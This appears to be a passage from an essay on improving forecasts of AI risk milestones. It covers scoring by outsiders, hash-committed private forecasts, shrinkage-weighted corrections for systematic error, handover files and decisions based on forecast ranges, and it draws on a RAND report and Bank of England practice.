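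*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes something similar on a larger scale. The report, which language models largely drafted under human direction, recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. It cites an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Practice may therefore help some forecasters, though two years of results on related benchmarks are weak evidence.

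Short-term questions are useful only if the answers change the forecast of the rare danger. Suppose a team gives a 40% chance that a model will pass a laboratory troubleshooting test this year. It puts the chance of a serious biological attack using AI within three years at 3% if a model passes and 1% if none does. Its overall estimate is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8%. Once the result is known, the team has to change its estimate to 3% or 1%, or explain what else it has learned that changed its mind.

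Sarma and colleagues concede that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. The St. Louis forecasters show that even a small change in the question can do this. In the example, the troubleshooting test checks the 40% but not the 3% or the 1%. The team can ask about more of the intermediate steps, such as whether novices using the model succeed in a supervised trial or whether paid attackers get past the filters. This would narrow the gap, but the team still could not calibrate its estimate of the attack itself.

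A team could also earn an excellent Brier score by choosing easy questions, such as whether each new model will beat the last one on some test. So an outsider should choose some of the questions, and the team should report its skill relative to a simple trend. If the trend would have scored 0.05 and the team scores 0.06, the team's skill is 1 − 0.06/0.05, or −20%. In the 2008 study, The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead had negative skill, so viewers would have done better using the average frequency of rain.

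### Scoring from outside the team

People tend to explain away their own misses, so someone who did not make the forecasts should decide how each question turned out and calculate the errors. Sarma and colleagues go further and want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The Bank of England offers a less demanding compromise, in which staff do the scoring but publish the code and data so that outsiders can repeat it.

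Few AI companies could publish a forecast of when their next model will become dangerous, but a company can keep its forecast private and prove later that it did not alter it. The company first publishes a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code that a program calculates from the text and that changes if any word changes. When the forecast is no longer sensitive, the company releases the text, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that it matches. The text needs to include a long random string, or a rival could hash likely forecasts until one matched the published code. The company could still cheat by publishing hashes of ten different forecasts and later revealing only the best, so the outside scorer should keep a numbered list of every question.

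None of this stops a manager from pressuring a forecaster before the forecast is recorded. The scorer could collect each person's forecast separately and give managers only the median, much as NASA removes pilots' names from safety reports. That would protect a lone dissenter from retaliation, but it would not help if the company hired only people who shared its managers' hopes. So a company's forecasts also need to be compared with those of a government institute or an independent group that has seen the same test results.

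### Correcting a run of misses

Suppose that a team has forecast twelve milestones, and that on average they arrived in half the predicted time. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Because the forecasts cover different lengths of time, the team should measure each error as a proportion:

error = log₂(actual time ÷ predicted time).

A milestone that takes half the predicted time scores −1, one that arrives on time scores 0, and one that takes twice as long scores +1. The team's average is −1. If at least ten of the team's twelve milestones were early, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and the team should have to change its next forecast or explain in writing why not.

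If that forecast is 24 months, correcting for the whole average error would cut it to 12. But some of the past error was probably chance, so the team multiplies the average by a weight:

weight = 12/(12 + 4) = 0.75

new forecast = 24 × 2^(−0.75) ≈ 14 months.

Adding 4 to the denominator has the same effect as adding four imaginary milestones that arrived exactly on time. For example, twelve errors of −1 and four of 0 average −0.75. The 4 is the variance of individual errors divided by the variance of lasting biases among similar teams, and it comes from the same reasoning as the shrinkage formula for the optimizer's curse. If individual errors have a standard deviation of one doubling and lasting biases have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the ratio is 1²/0.5² = 4.

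Nobody yet knows the right number for AI risk bodies. With 1 instead of 4 the new forecast would be about 13 months, and with 12 it would be 17, so after a dozen misses the exact choice matters less than making some correction. The weight matters most when the record is short:

| Independent milestones, averaging half the predicted time | Weight | A 24-month forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 21 months |
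| 4 | 0.50 | 17 months |
| 12 | 0.75 | 14 months |
| 36 | 0.90 | 13 months |

One startling result therefore moves the forecast by three months instead of twelve. But the team must count only independent evidence. If three new models produced all twelve results, the team has closer to three observations, which gives a weight of 3/7 and a forecast of about 18 months.

Scoring only the milestones that have arrived can mislead the team even more, because it would mistake some of its luck for a bias. Suppose the team originally asked about sixteen milestones, and the other four have still not arrived after twice the predicted time. Each has an error of at least +1, so the average across all sixteen is at least −0.5. The weight is now 16/20, and the new forecast is at least 18 months.

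The register should keep both the original forecast and the corrected one. If the next milestone takes 14 months, the corrected forecast was right but the original was still much too long. A new analyst who saw only the corrected forecasts would find no bias, drop the correction and bring the old error back. Keeping both also helps show whether forecasters have started to offset the correction in advance, as project promoters can do with cost estimates.

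If the team thinks the correction is wrong, it can override it by giving written reasons. For example, the team may have already adjusted for its past errors when it estimated 24 months, so the rule would correct the same bias twice. The outside scorer should record these exceptions and compare their accuracy with that of the corrections they replaced. If the exceptions are usually less accurate, the team should need approval from someone more senior to make one.

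The weight does not protect against a bias that reverses, as the Bank's wage errors did. A team that had learned to expect AI sooner would be badly wrong if the growth of computing power suddenly slowed. The team could let each correction expire after a year unless recent errors are still in the same direction, though it would then have to relearn some lessons.

### Handing the lesson on

When a forecaster leaves, the successor needs a short handover file as well as the register. The file should explain the current correction, the misses behind it, and any exceptions the team made and how they turned out. It should also list near misses that never became formal questions. The successor could make a forecast before opening the file, so that the team gets an opinion its history hasn't yet influenced.

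A file like this can preserve a bad rule as easily as a good one, so the risk body should record what evidence would lead it to drop each correction, such as six milestones in a row that arrived later than the corrected date.

### Decisions based on a range

Even after the correction, the team will often be wrong. If its forecasts are still typically off by a factor of two, a forecast of 14 months has an 80% range of roughly 6 to 36 months. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and work starts at once. The original forecast of 24 months left a year to spare, but with errors of that size there was still about a 17% chance that the danger would arrive before the safeguard was ready. On the corrected forecast, the chance is 40%.

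Waiting another six months adds about 18 percentage points to the risk of being late under the original forecast and 22 under the corrected one. If being late costs £10 million, that added risk has an expected cost of £1.8 million or £2.2 million, both more than the £1 million that waiting saves. The team should therefore start now, and using the range would have led to that decision even with a biased forecast. The team can also reduce the risk by doing the cheap work early. If it has a tested design that it can build in eight months, the chance of being late falls from 40% to about 21%.

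These sums can leave out the harms of preparing early. Sarma and colleagues note that a planner can justify almost any precaution by citing a possible catastrophe, and that the innovations lost to bad rules are hard to count. They recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. But they warn against triggers that automatically set off a response, because people dispute what a threshold means even as AI crosses it. A sensible middle course is for a trigger to require the body to make a decision by a fixed date and give its reasons, without prescribing what it decides.

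### Warnings that prevent the event

A good warning may look wrong afterward because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Suppose a team estimates a 30% chance that criminals will misuse a model within a year if it has no filter, and a 5% chance if it has one. The company adds the filter, and no misuse occurs that year. Scorers can count only the 5% forecast, because the company never released the model without the filter. The team also cannot claim that its warning worked, because it had estimated a 70% chance of no misuse even without the filter.

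Central bankers face the same difficulty. In *Central reservations*, a speech at the Bank of England, Taylor described conditional forecasts as "what-if" exercises, which will justifiably miss if the conditions do not hold. An AI risk body can check more of its conditional forecasts than a central bank can. For example, it could keep an unfiltered copy of the model in a secure laboratory and ask testers to attack both versions. This would show whether the filter blocked anything dangerous, but not whether a criminal would have tried to attack the model.

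The exception is easy to abuse because a team could describe any false alarm as a success. The register entry should therefore list in advance the actions that would cancel the question. If the company does something else, or does nothing, the forecast still counts.

### Strength of the evidence for each element

No organisation has tested the whole procedure. The evidence for its parts varies a good deal:

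| Rank | Element | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A register that forecasters consult before each forecast | In a randomised experiment, looking up past returns removed over a third of investors' excess optimism | The researchers measured the effect only minutes later |
| 2 | Many short-range questions, scored quickly | Weather forecasters became well calibrated under these conditions | Nobody isolated the effect of feedback |
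| 3 | Scoring by an outsider | In experiments, people judged other people's results with less bias than their own | Few tests took place inside organisations |
| 4 | A default correction | Past cost overruns helped to predict those of other buildings | Biases can reverse, and forecasters can offset the rule |
| 5 | Decisions based on a range | The benefit follows from arithmetic if the range is right | Forecasters' ranges are often too narrow |
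| 6 | A handover file | Organisations can lose knowledge quickly | Nobody has tested such files in a forecasting office |

The order reflects the evidence, not the likely benefit. A handover file takes an afternoon to write, so it may be worth having even though it comes last. The default correction most needs a proper trial, because a bad correction could make forecasts worse. A body could test it without risking any decisions, by recording the original and corrected forecasts side by side and checking which came closer. If the bias in the example were real, about 35 independent questions would probably be enough to show it. One body settling twelve a year would need three years. Four such bodies could pool their results and finish within a year, provided their questions did not all depend on the same few models.
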